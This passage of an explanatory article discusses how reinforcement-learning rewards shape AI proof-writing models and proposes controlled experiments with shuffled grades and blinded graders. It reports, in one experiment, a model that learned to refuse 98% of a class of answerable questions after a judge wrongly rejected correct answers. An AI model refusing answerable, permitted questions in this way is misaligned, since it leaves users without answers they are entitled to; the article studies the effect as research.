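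So a few more tries alone don't explain the extra problems the imitation specialist solved. Because its examples come from another model, imitation can introduce arguments that the trained model would rarely write by itself. The result doesn't prove that the reinforcement specialist would still fail after 10,000 attempts.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 reinforcement-learning experiments in which models of 7–8 billion parameters answered factual questions from memory or declined to answer. Models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and declined if they disagreed. Training had only removed the need for repeated sampling. Recalling facts is very different from building a proof, but this result is a reason to make the same comparison for proof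 writers.

Qu and colleagues also see little sign of new kinds of ideas in QED-Nano. The model tends to work through problems by calculation and rarely finds an elegant insight early. They suspect that current reinforcement learning refines one line of reasoning more than it encourages a search for others.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

Google DeepMind has published that AlphaProof's reward comes from checking formal proofs in Lean. Much less is known about the leading systems that write proofs in prose. Qu and colleagues describe the training of the proprietary systems that reached gold level at IMO 2025 as largely undisclosed.

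Google DeepMind built ProofAutoGrader to grade proofs automatically and published it as a tool for scoring a benchmark. The company could also use the grades as rewards, but the grader's existence doesn't show how the company trained Deep Think.

The same caution applies to the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Even if every one is correct, they show what a finished system achieved and aren't evidence for one source of reward over another. Answer rewards, model grades, formal checks, imitation and a great deal of search could all have contributed. The total also means little without the number of problems attempted, since 722 proofs from 1,000 problems would be a far higher success rate than 722 from 100,000.

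### An experiment that would isolate the reward

A developer could test whether graded rewards yield better proofs by training the same model in four ways: with imitation only, with graded rewards only, with both, and with neither. Experiments with QED-Nano and NVIDIA's models each cover some of these combinations. The table gives ProofBench percentages for QED-Nano and jury points after search for NVIDIA's models.

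| | No graded rewards | Graded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No added imitation | QED-Nano 19.5%; NVIDIA 162 | QED-Nano: curves only; NVIDIA 180 |
| Imitation | QED-Nano 33.3%; NVIDIA 165 | QED-Nano 44.9%; NVIDIA: not reported |

Two more versions would show whether the grades matter. One would train on answer rewards for the same number of steps, the comparison missing from SU-01. The other would train on shuffled grades. The judge would grade every rollout, and a program would then randomly reassign the grades among the finished rollouts within each problem. Unfinished rollouts would still get 0. If this version improved as much as the one with real grades, the gain would have come from learning to finish rather than from the judge's assessment of the proofs.

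Controls without a judge can do surprisingly well. Yue and Vance rewarded models for matching the answer that most of their samples gave before training, and these models earned as much reward as models trained with the answer key. The same control wouldn't work for proofs, which have no single answer to vote on, but a developer could try it on problems that have one.

All six versions should use the same problems, and those trained by reinforcement should use the same number of rollouts. The developer would then test each version in single attempts and in a search with one fixed verifier. NVIDIA's models checked their own proofs, so their results combined improvements in writing with improvements in checking.

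The test needs far more than 30 problems. Suppose the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across problems. With 150 problems, the average difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, just enough to detect a gain of 5. Nemotron-IMO-Bench, which Moshkov and colleagues released with their system, has 200 problems written for the benchmark. The problems are now public, so they suit only models whose training data predates the release.

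Repeating each training run four times and taking one proof per problem from each run would give 3,600 proofs. At the pace of ProofVerifier's annotators, grading each proof once would take about 375 hours in total. The graders shouldn't know which version wrote each proof, and they should record the method it uses as well as its score. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, the judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of new questions of that kind, and the loss didn't show in its overall accuracy. A model trained to write proofs could stop using induction or synthetic geometry in the same way.

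To find out whether graded rewards create new abilities, the developer would also need perhaps 1,000 attempts per problem from each version of the model, with and without those rewards. People can't read that many proofs, but a judge model that wasn't used in training could select the likely successes for them to check. If the version without graded rewards eventually solves the same problems, the rewards have mainly made success more frequent.
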